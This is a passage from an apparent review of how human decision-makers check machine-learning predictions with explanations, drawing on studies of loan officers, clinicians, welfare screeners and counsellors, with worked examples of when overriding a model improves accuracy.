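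The researchers then built a prototype that asked users to compare their own criteria in pairs. For each possible source of money, it showed a score calculated from those criteria next to the system's suggestion, so users could see where the two differed. Seven experts tried it on invented data, with suggestions the researchers had fixed in advance. All seven made positive remarks about their sense of control, but four questioned the system at some point. Three wanted more detailed explanations or more information, such as emails and contract correspondence. Four found comparing their criteria hard work, probably because they had rarely had to explain how they make such decisions.

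Chromik and colleagues draw on earlier research to distinguish two reasons why a person and a system may disagree. In an "awareness gap", the person knows something relevant that the system does not, as when a loan officer knows that the missed payments fell within a stay in hospital. In a "persuasion gap", both have the same information but weigh it differently, as when a colleague thinks that a high income should lower the risk by more than 6.5 points. The model's three contributions reveal only the disagreement about income.

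At the carmaker BMW, assessors decide what share of a repair's cost, from 0 to 100 per cent, the company will contribute when the warranty doesn't cover it. A model can recommend a share. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 36 people who work on these goodwill requests, including 16 assessors. The respondents saw descriptions and examples of four kinds of explanation and favoured local feature importance, a feature attribution. The assessors' ratings of it differed significantly from those of the other groups, and support was strongest among the developers and the specialists who oversee the process.

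In a second survey, 23 people, 11 of them assessors, chose between two written and two graphical versions of such an explanation. Their favourite was a text that contrasted the factors for and against a payment and compared the model's recommendation with what the car dealer had requested for the customer. The preference is clear, but its size is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the share of assessors who preferred this text runs from 39 to 90 per cent. Respondents also agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and they expected the system to help them work better, though only a trial could show whether it does.

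In interviews for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), fraud analysts who had just taken part in experiments with explanations said they wanted to verify the explanations easily against other parts of the data or their team's usual practice. They also said it would help to know how accurate an explanation had been for previous transactions. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tried a display of similar past cases with analysts at a major Dutch bank, who found it useful and easy to use.

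In *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2024) report that three doctors and small groups of people from retail and energy preferred feature importance and counterfactuals. The doctors particularly valued counterfactuals because they might help patients understand their condition and keep to their treatment. That is a reason to show counterfactuals to patients, but it doesn't establish whether doctors would use them to check a prediction.

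### What people do with a prediction

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study of a team developing a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers asked clinicians at a Norwegian hospital which explanations would make them trust the system and showed them mock-ups, but the clinicians could not say. The team then gave three clinicians predictions without explanations for nine real infants and waited to see what they would ask. One of the researchers spent 73 hours observing the clinicians.

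For the first infant, the system and the clinicians agreed that the risk was low, and nobody asked for anything. For the second, the clinicians were slightly worried, but the system estimated the risk at 1 per cent. Hanne, a specialist in the condition, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video. The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves. One clinician replayed a ten-second passage several times, saying very little, until her two colleagues saw the same signs.

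The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of the video. When the system gave the third infant a risk of 8 per cent, Hanne and a colleague went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose, and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that a clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. Several developers were surprised that the graph was enough. They had expected clinicians to want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP, and one developer admitted that the team had assumed users wanted the same things it did.

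The clinicians seriously disagreed with the prediction for the eighth infant, which put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76 per cent. They had judged the risk to be low. Hanne first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, in which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely. Nobody could know at the time whether the prediction was right, because a confident diagnosis is usually possible only at one to two years of age.

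Sporsem and colleagues record behaviour, which makes their study more informative than most surveys, but it covers only three clinicians and nine infants. The team could show each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the clinicians were mostly reviewing decisions they had already made. They may also have read too much into the graph, which showed only when the model's predicted risk was high. The clinicians themselves identified the clenched fist as the reason, and the model may have reacted to something else in the same seconds.

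Child-welfare workers have much less time for such a comparison. For *Sibyl* (2021), researchers watched screeners in a Colorado county decide, without a model, which reports about children to investigate. A team usually reached its decision after one or two minutes of discussion, so an explanation that takes five minutes to read would be useless to them.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a similar service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there hear the allegation and can consult hundreds of items of administrative data about the people involved. A model condenses this data into one risk score, which the county introduced partly for cases in which the call leaves the risk unclear. The score does not include what the caller reported, so every case has an awareness gap, and the workers have to combine the two sources themselves.

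Clinicians in the workshops described in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) also found visual explanations potentially confusing and slow to read in a busy clinic, especially when they had to work out how several features together had led to a diagnosis. In the workshops and a pilot study, clinicians said that local explanations strengthened their trust, particularly when the explanations agreed with their clinical knowledge. That trust is understandable but risky, because a prediction can be wrong even when its explanation agrees with what the clinician knows.

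Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, observed and interviewed six home-care nurses in Germany during their normal shifts and interviewed six AI experts. They attribute the question "How did the algorithm decide?" to people who validate models and "Why does this make sense?" to practitioners. They based this distinction partly on their reading of earlier literature, then related the nurses' statements and behaviour to that literature.

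The two questions can't be separated as neatly in a plausibility check. An explanation can make sense without giving the actual reasons for the model's prediction, as with the written explanation of the loan. Meske and colleagues accept that explanations for practitioners must remain faithful, and see the two approaches as complementary.

Users' needs also depend on what an organisation wants from the model. Interviews for *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) covered two uses of models against financial crime. One model closes low-risk alerts automatically, and information about it mainly helps developers validate which alerts it closes. Another is meant to help investigators file reports on suspicious activity sooner. Explanations of single predictions matter more in the second case, because a person must still decide on each alert.

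### Five tasks

The list below combines the legal requirements with the studies' findings, because no statute or study contains a complete list of what a decision-maker must do with a prediction. It uses the loan application as the example.

| Task | Question it answers | The loan officer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model's reasons with one's own knowledge | Do these reasons make sense to someone who knows the field? | Should missed payments count more than four times as much as a high income? |
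| Checking the model's facts and experience | Did the model have the right information about this case, and has it learned from enough similar ones? | Are the missed payments real, and did the training data include borrowers like her? |
| Weighing the alternatives | What supports a different outcome, and how close is it? | What would have to be different for the model to predict repayment? |
| Choosing the action | What should happen, given this prediction? | Refuse, approve, lend less or ask for a guarantor? |
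| Recording the grounds | Why was this the decision, and could someone else follow it later? | Which facts settled the matter, and which did not? |

Comparing reasons has the broadest support. Under German company law, directors should read an expert's reasons and judge whether they are convincing. Participants in EUCA and the fraud analysts asked for a way to do the same with a model, and the Norwegian clinicians did so as soon as they had a graph.

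Decision-makers need to check facts and experience separately because a model can weigh its inputs sensibly and still be wrong about the case. If the recorded missed payments are a clerical error, an officer who asks only whether missed payments should matter will accept the prediction and refuse the loan. The ISION judgment addresses this problem by requiring directors to give their adviser a full account of the circumstances. Participants in EUCA wanted to inspect the inputs for the same reason, and some wanted to know whether the training data included people like them.

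There is less evidence that decision-makers weigh alternatives. Under ISION, an opinion that favours one of several competing interests without giving reasons fails the check, and the EU AI Act will require that overseers be able to disregard or override an output. Doing either seriously means considering what else might be true. BMW's assessors said they preferred a text with arguments on both sides, but this is only a stated preference. The evidence of actual behaviour comes mainly from Hanne, who went back to the video and looked for evidence against her own conclusion.

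How credible a prediction has to be depends on what someone intends to do with it, so choosing the action is part of the check. The Norwegian clinicians could respond to a prediction they did not believe by watching the child more closely, which does little harm if the prediction is wrong. They would have needed far better grounds to start treatment. A loan officer with doubts about the score may likewise find it credible enough to ask for a guarantor, but not to refuse the loan. The law mostly leaves the choice of action to the decision-maker, and the support for it comes from Amarasinghe and colleagues and from child-welfare screeners who offer services instead of an investigation.

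The need to record the grounds for a decision comes mainly from the law, in particular from the burden of proof on German directors. Few people in these studies mentioned it unprompted. When Jin and colleagues asked about reports, participants wanted a summary of the key factors, and some also wanted the model's certainty and the amount of training data behind the prediction. Construction experts had difficulty stating their own criteria, which suggests that many decision-makers would need help recording their grounds even if the model's explanation were perfect.

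People rarely go through all five tasks unprompted. The clinicians asked no questions about the first infant because the prediction matched their view, and participants in EUCA expected to do the same. A director has a legal duty to check even welcome advice. This duty makes sense because, if the loan officer and the model make the same mistake about the applicant, the officer sees no disagreement that would prompt a question, and the mistake goes uncorrected unless someone checks anyway.

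## Comparing the model's reasons with what the decision-maker knows

To judge whether a model's reasons make sense, a loan officer has to read them, recall what should matter for such a loan, notice any mismatch and decide what it means, and the officer can make a mistake at any of these steps.

These explanations are harder to read than they look. The officer sees +29 points for missed payments, +19.5 for the short time in the job and −6.5 for the high income, all of which are differences from the average applicant. The officer could easily make the mistake of subtracting 29 points from the score to find the risk without the missed payments. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people without technical training overestimate how well they understand such explanations. The researchers showed SHAP values in a spreadsheet-like display to 40 people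 in supervised sessions and to 107 crowd workers. Participants thought less of their own understanding after the researchers had tested it.

An explanation does not contain the knowledge an officer needs to recall what should matter. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) builds on a distinction between how a model makes a decision and how the decision should be made. An attribution describes only how the model makes it, so the officer has to know which facts are relevant, in which direction they should count and roughly how strongly. Most officers could say that missed payments should matter more than income, but few could say whether they should matter twice or four times as much.

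Mismatches about size therefore deserve the least confidence. Suppose the officer thinks that a high income should lower the risk by more than 6.5 points. The Shapley value of 6.5 points is an average over all orders in which the facts could come in. If the officer already knows about the missed payments and the short time in the job, learning of the high income lowers the expected prediction from 0.70 to 0.62, or 8 points, so part of the disagreement comes from how the Shapley value summarises the model.

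Any remaining mismatch can have several causes. The model may have learned a pattern that doesn't hold for new applicants. It may have learned a real pattern that the officer doesn't know about, for example that high earners who miss payments tend to have large debts elsewhere. Or the explanation may not accurately reflect how the model made its prediction. The three contributions look the same in all these cases, so the officer can't identify the cause from them and has to consult the file, colleagues or someone who knows the training data.

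### Three kinds of intuition

Chen and colleagues watched people make this comparison. They use "intuition" to mean the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a decision from knowledge or experience. They chose 26 participants from 237 volunteers in the United States, most of them software engineers, data scientists, researchers or doctoral students. Nearly three-quarters had graduate degrees, and 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning.

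Half the participants looked at details such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours and judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and guessed whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. After five practice cases with feedback, each participant decided 16 cases alone. They then decided the same cases again in a different order, while thinking aloud, with a model's prediction and an explanation for each.

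For eight of these cases, participants saw a feature attribution produced with LIME, shown as a bar chart for incomes and as coloured words in the biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. In ordinary tests, the models were correct for 81 per cent of incomes and 75 per cent of biographies. The researchers chose extra errors for the experiment, so the model was right in 10 of the 16 cases, or 62.5 per cent.

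Participants sometimes had an intuition about the outcome before they considered the explanation. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they believed that drivers who haul private goods earn quite a lot. Another saw a 55-hour working week and immediately chose the higher income. When a strong intuition matched the prediction, participants decided quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation. Those with a weak intuition studied the explanation closely and tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong.

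Participants also had intuitions about which facts should count and how much, and they used these to look for flaws in the explanation. Some combined several facts into a new one, such as a career stage inferred from age, education and occupation, and then objected that the model gave age too little weight. One participant noticed that the model had used the word "university" in a biography but not "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not a professor.

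Finally, participants had intuitions about the limits of AI. Some, mostly those with experience of machine learning, discounted predictions that relied heavily on gender, or doubted that a model could handle a biography in an unusual format. When the explanation showed similar cases, most participants recognised a prediction as unreliable if they saw that the model had been wrong about those cases too.

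All three kinds of intuition gave participants reasons to override a prediction, but the reasons were not always good, and some participants overrode correct predictions.

### Why similar cases helped more than attributions

With attributions, participants were right in 61 per cent of the income cases and 64 per cent of the biographies, compared with 61 and 60 per cent when they decided alone. With similar cases, they were right in 71 per cent of the cases in both tasks, which was better than they or the model did alone. The table shows the totals of the counts that Chen and colleagues report for the two tasks.

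| Model's prediction | Participant's answer when alone | Right in the end, with attributions | Right in the end, with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| right | wrong | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| wrong | right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| wrong | wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |

When the model was right, participants did equally well with both kinds of explanation and answered correctly in 114 of 130 cases. When it was wrong, they answered correctly in 34 of 78 cases if the explanation showed similar cases, but in only 16 of 78 if it showed attributions.

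Attributions interfered with participants' own intuition about the outcome. One participant complained that the coloured words made them "think less". In 18 cases, participants who had answered correctly on their own switched to the model's wrong answer after seeing an attribution. In eight of these they admitted their own intuition was weak, in six they agreed with the explanation, and in four they disagreed with it but followed the model anyway. When the explanation consisted of similar cases, participants could more easily set it aside until they had read the case they were deciding.

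Participants also objected to details in the attributions. Six times, a participant who had agreed with the model on the right answer switched to a wrong one, mainly because they disagreed with something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of one feature. This never happened when participants saw similar cases, which didn't require them to judge exact weights and from which they sometimes learned something new. One participant saw the same organisation in a similar biography, worked out that it had to do with teaching, and changed the answer from psychologist to teacher.

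Similar cases seem to have helped mainly because they exposed the model's mistakes. For 23 of its 78 wrong predictions, the model had also been wrong about both similar cases, and this was true of none of its 130 right predictions. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23 cases but in only 14 of the other 55, or about a quarter, which is not much better than the fifth they got right with attributions. So the advantage came largely from information about the model's record on similar people rather than about its reasons. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin fits this reading. It found no advantage for similar cases but, as Chen and colleagues point out, it showed only cases that the model had predicted correctly.

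The experiment was small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The improvement with similar cases was statistically significant for biographies but only marginally so for incomes. Participants were not experts in either task, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. The extra errors also made it more worthwhile to override the models than it would be at their ordinary accuracy. Participants did not reliably know which explanations helped them. Eleven preferred attributions, but seven of those eleven had done better with similar cases.

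### Credible reasons for wrong predictions, and odd reasons for right ones

The comparison helps only when good reasons accompany correct predictions, and often they don't. In the loan model, every applicant with the same three answers gets the same score and the same three contributions. The reasons for refusal are equally credible for the 38 in 100 who would repay and the 62 who would default, so the decision-maker can't tell them apart by comparing reasons.

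Credible reasons can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants judged news articles for political bias with the help of a large language model. The model's explanations raised their confidence even when its label differed from the reference label, and explanations that pointed to explicit evidence in the article were the most persuasive. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the prediction first and then the explanation, so the effect of each could be measured separately. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time after the prediction and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The study found no significant evidence that the effect of the explanation depended on whether the prediction was correct.

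A correct prediction can come with reasons that seem odd to the decision-maker when the model has learned something the decision-maker doesn't believe. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there assess whether each newly unemployed person is likely to stay out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 counsellors at six job centres received a model's assessment of low, medium or high risk. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that contributed most to the assessment, according to SHAP. All the counsellors could keep the model's assessment or replace it.

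The model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors seem to have believed the opposite. The researchers inferred this from how counsellors without explanations changed the model's assessments. Among 5,728 high-risk predictions, showing college education as one of the reasons lowered the accuracy of the final assessment by about 10 percentage points. Most of the loss came from cases where counsellors changed the prediction. Wan and colleagues suggest that the surprising reason distracted counsellors from other facts about the person.

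The researchers assigned explanations by job centre, so other differences between the six centres may explain part of the result. The job seekers were also looking for work during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the link between education and unemployment may have been unusual. Wan and colleagues accept that a counsellor's belief could sometimes contain useful knowledge that the model lacks, and that an organisation can't know in advance whether a conflict between that belief and the model will improve decisions or make them worse.

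### When an odd reason justifies a reversal

Suppose a yes/no model, unrelated to the loan model, is right 80 per cent of the time. The person who uses it finds its reasons odd for half of its errors and a fifth of its correct predictions. In 1,000 cases, these rates give the following numbers.

| | Odd reasons | Credible reasons | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Prediction right | 160 | 640 | 800 |
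| All | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Odd reasons are two and a half times as common among the errors as among the correct predictions, so they are some evidence that a prediction is wrong. But only 100 of the 260 predictions with odd reasons, or 38 per cent, are wrong. A person who reverses all 260 corrects 100 errors and makes 160 correct predictions wrong. The number of correct predictions falls from 800 to 740, and accuracy from 80 to 74 per cent.

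Reversing improves accuracy only if more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $h$ the share of its errors with odd reasons, and $a$ the share of its correct predictions with odd reasons. The condition is then

$$e\,h > (1-e)\,a \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{h}{a} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, odd reasons alone justify overruling it only if they are more than four times as common among errors as among correct predictions. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, they must be more than 19 times as common. Odd reasons alone are therefore weaker grounds for overruling a more accurate model. This rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which a lender may not do.

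Examining a case more closely can improve accuracy even when reversing the model's prediction would reduce it. Suppose the person sets the prediction aside in the 260 odd-looking cases, examines each one and gets 70 per cent of them right. The person then gets 182 right, compared with the model's 160, and overall accuracy rises to 82 per cent. The closer look is worthwhile if the person gets more than 62 per cent of these cases right, which is the model's accuracy on them.

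Even if a closer look corrected every error it covered, accuracy would rise only to 90 per cent, because the other 100 errors have credible reasons and so would not be examined. Of the 740 predictions with credible reasons, 14 per cent are wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all predictions. Credible reasons should therefore make the person only somewhat more confident in the prediction.

### Should explanations be made to look reasonable?

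If odd reasons cause trouble, a developer might choose the explanation method whose reasons look most sensible, and this is common practice. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced explanation methods. Of the 181 that tested their method quantitatively, 68 used "plausibility", meaning how convincing people find an explanation, which is often measured by its agreement with human reasons. The paper argues that developers should stop choosing methods this way, even when the methods are faithful to the model.

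The paper compares an explanation method to a microscope because the method should reveal how the model decides. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, it rejects human reasons as the standard for judging whether a method does this. If a developer switches to a method with more convincing explanations without changing the model, the model makes as many errors as before, but more of them come with convincing explanations. The paper calls these "misleading explanations".

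The researchers tested this with 16 explanation methods on a model that grades brain tumours from MRI scans. They measured plausibility by how much of the highlighted area lay within the tumour. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This is partly true by definition, because only a highly plausible explanation can count as misleading. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and there were too few of the more faithful ones to test separately. The result is a good reason not to choose a method by its average plausibility, but it doesn't show how much harm doing so causes.

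The paper also proves that explanations that are equally convincing for right and wrong predictions can't produce complementary performance, in which person and model together decide better than either alone. The person then accepts right and wrong predictions equally often, and their joint accuracy is a weighted average of the person's accuracy and the model's. For instance, if a person who is right 70 per cent of the time accepts 60 per cent of the predictions of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, together they are right 76 per cent of the time. To do better than the model, the person must accept right predictions sufficiently more often than wrong ones. In the 80 per cent example, the person accepts 80 per cent of the right predictions and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, a difference just large enough for the closer look to help.

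It is uncertain whether real explanations differ enough in this way. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, the same researchers found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. In another study, they found that plausibility correlated with the quality of the model's predictions about brain tumours, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) take the opposite view in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*. They want faithful explanations for verifying a model and plausible ones "to satisfy end users". In one of their examples, a model classifies a restaurant review as positive or negative, and the review says there is "nothing better than hot sausages" there. The positive word "better" contributes 1.2, so it comes first in a plain list of contributions. But the model also subtracts 0.9 because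 "nothing" precedes a positive word. That leaves a net contribution of 0.3, which makes "hot sausages", at 0.5, the more important reason. Their method takes such relations into account. On clothing reviews, its scores had a correlation of about 0.69 with human judgements, compared with 0.53 for the plain list.

The odd-looking explanation in this example ignored an interaction in the model, and correcting that fault made the explanation more reasonable. An implausible explanation can therefore be a useful warning to the developer. However, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested plausibility only on predictions to which the model gave a probability above 90 per cent, to keep the model's errors from affecting the result. This excluded most of the cases in which a convincing explanation might do harm.

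Human tests of explanation methods have a related problem. Researchers often ask people to use explanations to predict what a model will do, which is easier if the model behaves as people expect. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) reports that two methods helped participants in the usual set-up, but that conclusions about what worked best changed when the researchers added more control conditions.

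Both sides can be right about coherence if readers judge it for themselves and developers don't tune the method to it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* likens an explanation to a statistical test, which nobody should design to favour one hypothesis. A loan officer is testing whether a prediction is credible, and the reasons can be evidence against it only if the method can produce odd ones. Suppose a developer tunes the method in the 80 per cent example until odd reasons are half as common as before among both right and wrong predictions. The person now has 130 odd-looking cases to examine and, as before, 38 per cent of them are wrong. But 150 errors now have credible reasons, up from 100, so even if the person corrects every error among the cases they examine, accuracy rises only to 85 per cent.

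The paper recommends tying plausibility to correctness by removing odd reasons only from the explanations of correct predictions, which would help. To do this, a developer needs a way to tell which predictions are likely to be correct. The developer could also give that information directly to the decision-maker, without changing the explanations.

### Confirmation bias

Leaving readers to judge whether a model's reasons fit what they know risks confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. According to the paper, attributions that match a person's intuition may only reinforce it, and when attributions contradict that intuition, the person often finds it easier to explain the difference away.

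*What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students read a case description, made a preliminary diagnosis, and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. In another experiment the paper describes, advice that agreed with people's first judgement increased their certainty more than advice that didn't.

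Decision-makers are sometimes right to trust a recommendation more when it matches their own judgement. Suppose a loan officer is right 70 per cent of the time and a model 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they agree 62 times and are both right in 56 of those, so the officer can be about 90 per cent confident in an answer on which they agree. But if the officer formed a view only after seeing the score, or if both rely on the same mistaken entry in the file, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Counting the model's reasons as further support for the prediction would also be a mistake, since they only describe how the model arrived at it.

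It can be hard to tell whether a plausible explanation leads people to accept a prediction. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* analyses data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded tumours on 25 scans each, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. The surgeons rated how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.5 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.8 when it did not. The paper takes this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make people more likely to accept a prediction. But many of the surgeons who agreed may have chosen the same grade before they saw the prediction, and may have rated the heatmap higher for that reason.

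Over time, explanations can also change the knowledge that people use to judge them. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 laypeople play an investment game and 153 real-estate professionals estimate listing prices for German apartments. Participants worked alone, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and an attribution. The attributions changed how participants weighed the available information and what they believed about the relationships behind it. Their beliefs shifted unevenly, in line with confirmation bias, so misconceptions could persist and accumulate. The new beliefs also affected related decisions outside the original task.

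A loan officer who has read hundreds of explanations may therefore no longer have an independent view to compare with the next one. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), an earlier paper by Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, hypothesized that counsellors grow more confident when the reasons they see overlap with their own, and warned that such differences in confidence can lead to biased decisions. The counsellors in the field experiment received no feedback on whether their assessments were right. Wan and colleagues recommend telling people where they and the model have each gone wrong, but a lender can do this only for the loans it grants.

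## Checking that the model has the right facts and experience for the case

A loan officer can find all of the model's reasons sensible and still refuse an applicant who should get the loan. Suppose the missed payments in the applicant's file belong to another customer with the same name. Missed payments should count heavily, but the predicted risk of 0.62 is based on the records of two people. When the officer corrects the entry and runs the model again, the predicted risk falls to about 0.20, and the lender grants the loan.

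### Errors in the inputs

An attribution can help the officer choose which entry to verify. Missed payments have the largest contribution, 29 points, so an officer with time to check only one fact would check that one. But the contribution would be 29 points whether or not the entry was true, because the method takes the recorded inputs as given. To discover the error, the officer needs a source outside the model, such as the original credit record or the applicant herself. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that the people affected can use explanations to spot inaccurate data and then appeal. A lender that showed applicants the reasons before deciding would hear about such errors sooner.

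The size of a contribution is only a rough guide to what needs checking, because a mistake matters only if it would change the decision. The two counterfactuals for this loan showed that the refusal depends on both the missed payments and the short time in the job, so both entries are worth checking. The income entry isn't, because the lender would refuse her at either income. Correcting one input also changes the contributions of the others. Without the missed payments, the short time in the job adds about 8 points instead of 19.5, because much of its effect came from the two together. After correcting an input, the officer therefore has to rerun both the model and the explanation.

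Attributions help least when something is missing from the file. A hypothetical second applicant has a high income, a new job and missed payments that her file doesn't show. The model gives her a risk of 0.20, and her apparently clean record contributes −3 points, the smallest of the three contributions. An officer who verifies only the inputs with large contributions would never check the one that is wrong.

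A fault of this kind affected the child-welfare service in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports about children to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* analyses their decisions from August 2016, when the county introduced its risk score, to December 2017. The score runs from 1 to 20. Database queries sometimes returned zeros for facts about a family's history, so the workers saw a wrong score, though it was usually close to the right one. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and the recalculated scores.

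The workers' decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent of the underestimated cases, whose displayed score was too low, for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations tended to support these choices. Social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, but in only 15 per cent of the other cases they investigated.

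Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The system marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers sent 66 per cent of the marked cases for investigation, and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake.

The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. They heard the call, could open the records that still held the correct history, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Anyone who judged a case from those sources would have come closer to the correct score than to the faulty one. The recalculated scores also reflect some later changes that the investigation itself may have revealed, such as a different adult being identified as the perpetrator. The researchers expect such changes to matter less than the zeros. The study is good evidence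 that access to the original records protects decisions against input errors, but weaker evidence that people can recognise a faulty score.

The county's tool displayed neither an explanation nor the values of its inputs. The researchers suggest that if it had shown them, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. The study tracked participants' eye movements while they considered an AI system's advice on a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. Several said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but the explanations had no significant effect on how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were.

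### Noticing an unusual case

A model can handle a combination of inputs badly even when each input is correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people notice this more easily when they can see how the model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw its formula, a sum in which each bathroom, for instance, added $350,000. The formula had either two or eight inputs, and everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments.

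The critical case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction was far too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In the first experiment, participants who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than participants who saw a black box, even though they had everything they needed to work out why it was too high. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result.

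The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated all the prices before the researchers introduced the model. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and tested this in the fourth. Without a warning, participants again corrected the prediction less if they saw the formula. When a red message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they corrected the prediction more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

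Too much information seems the most likely explanation, since the eight-input formula also led to the worst estimates for ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. The participants were laypeople using one simple model, and they saw its whole formula, which is more than an attribution contains. Still, a loan officer who reads the contributions before the file could miss an odd combination in the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people make their own prediction before seeing the model's. That works only if the model has not already shaped their view. In a pilot study, participants who had used the two-input formula on earlier apartments made first guesses closer to its next prediction, which they had not yet seen.

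### Facts the model never received

If the missed payments are real but date from a stay in hospital, the data contain no error, and the officer knows a fact that is missing from the model's inputs. No explanation calculated from those inputs can contain this fact. An explanation method uses the model, the applicant's input values and perhaps the training data. These are all the same for two applicants with identical inputs, so both get the same explanation even if only one was in hospital.

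The score can be accurate for the whole group but wrong for some of its members. Suppose 100 applicants have the same three answers, and 62 of them would default, as the model predicts. Ten of the 100 missed their payments while in hospital, and only three of those ten would default. Their risk is 30 per cent, well below the lender's limit, while the risk for the other 90 is about 66 per cent.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* calls cases that look the same to a model "algorithmically indistinguishable" and uses them to test whether experts contribute anything of their own. If an expert's judgements track the outcomes among such cases, the expert must be using information the algorithm lacks. A lender could run this test on its officers, but only if it lent to some of the applicants they advised against.

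An explanation can show that the model did not use a fact. The three contributions account for the entire difference between the average of 0.20 and the score of 0.62, so the officer can conclude that the model did not use the hospital stay. An explanation that lists only the most important inputs doesn't allow this conclusion. The employment counsellors in the study by Wan and colleagues saw six features, and the model might still have used a fact that was not among them.

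Decision-makers often don't know what the model has taken into account. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which child-welfare screeners were unsure which information the model had and wanted more help with this. An officer in that position can ignore the hospital stay, wrongly assuming that the model has already allowed for it, or make the opposite mistake and count a fact twice.

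Double counting can have a large effect. In the loan model, once the other two facts are known, learning of the short time in the job raises the expected risk from 0.33 to 0.62. The odds (the ratio of defaults to repayments) rise from about 0.49 to 1.63, a factor of 3.3. An officer who doesn't realise that the score already includes job tenure might make the same adjustment again, which would raise the odds to 5.4 and the risk to 0.84.

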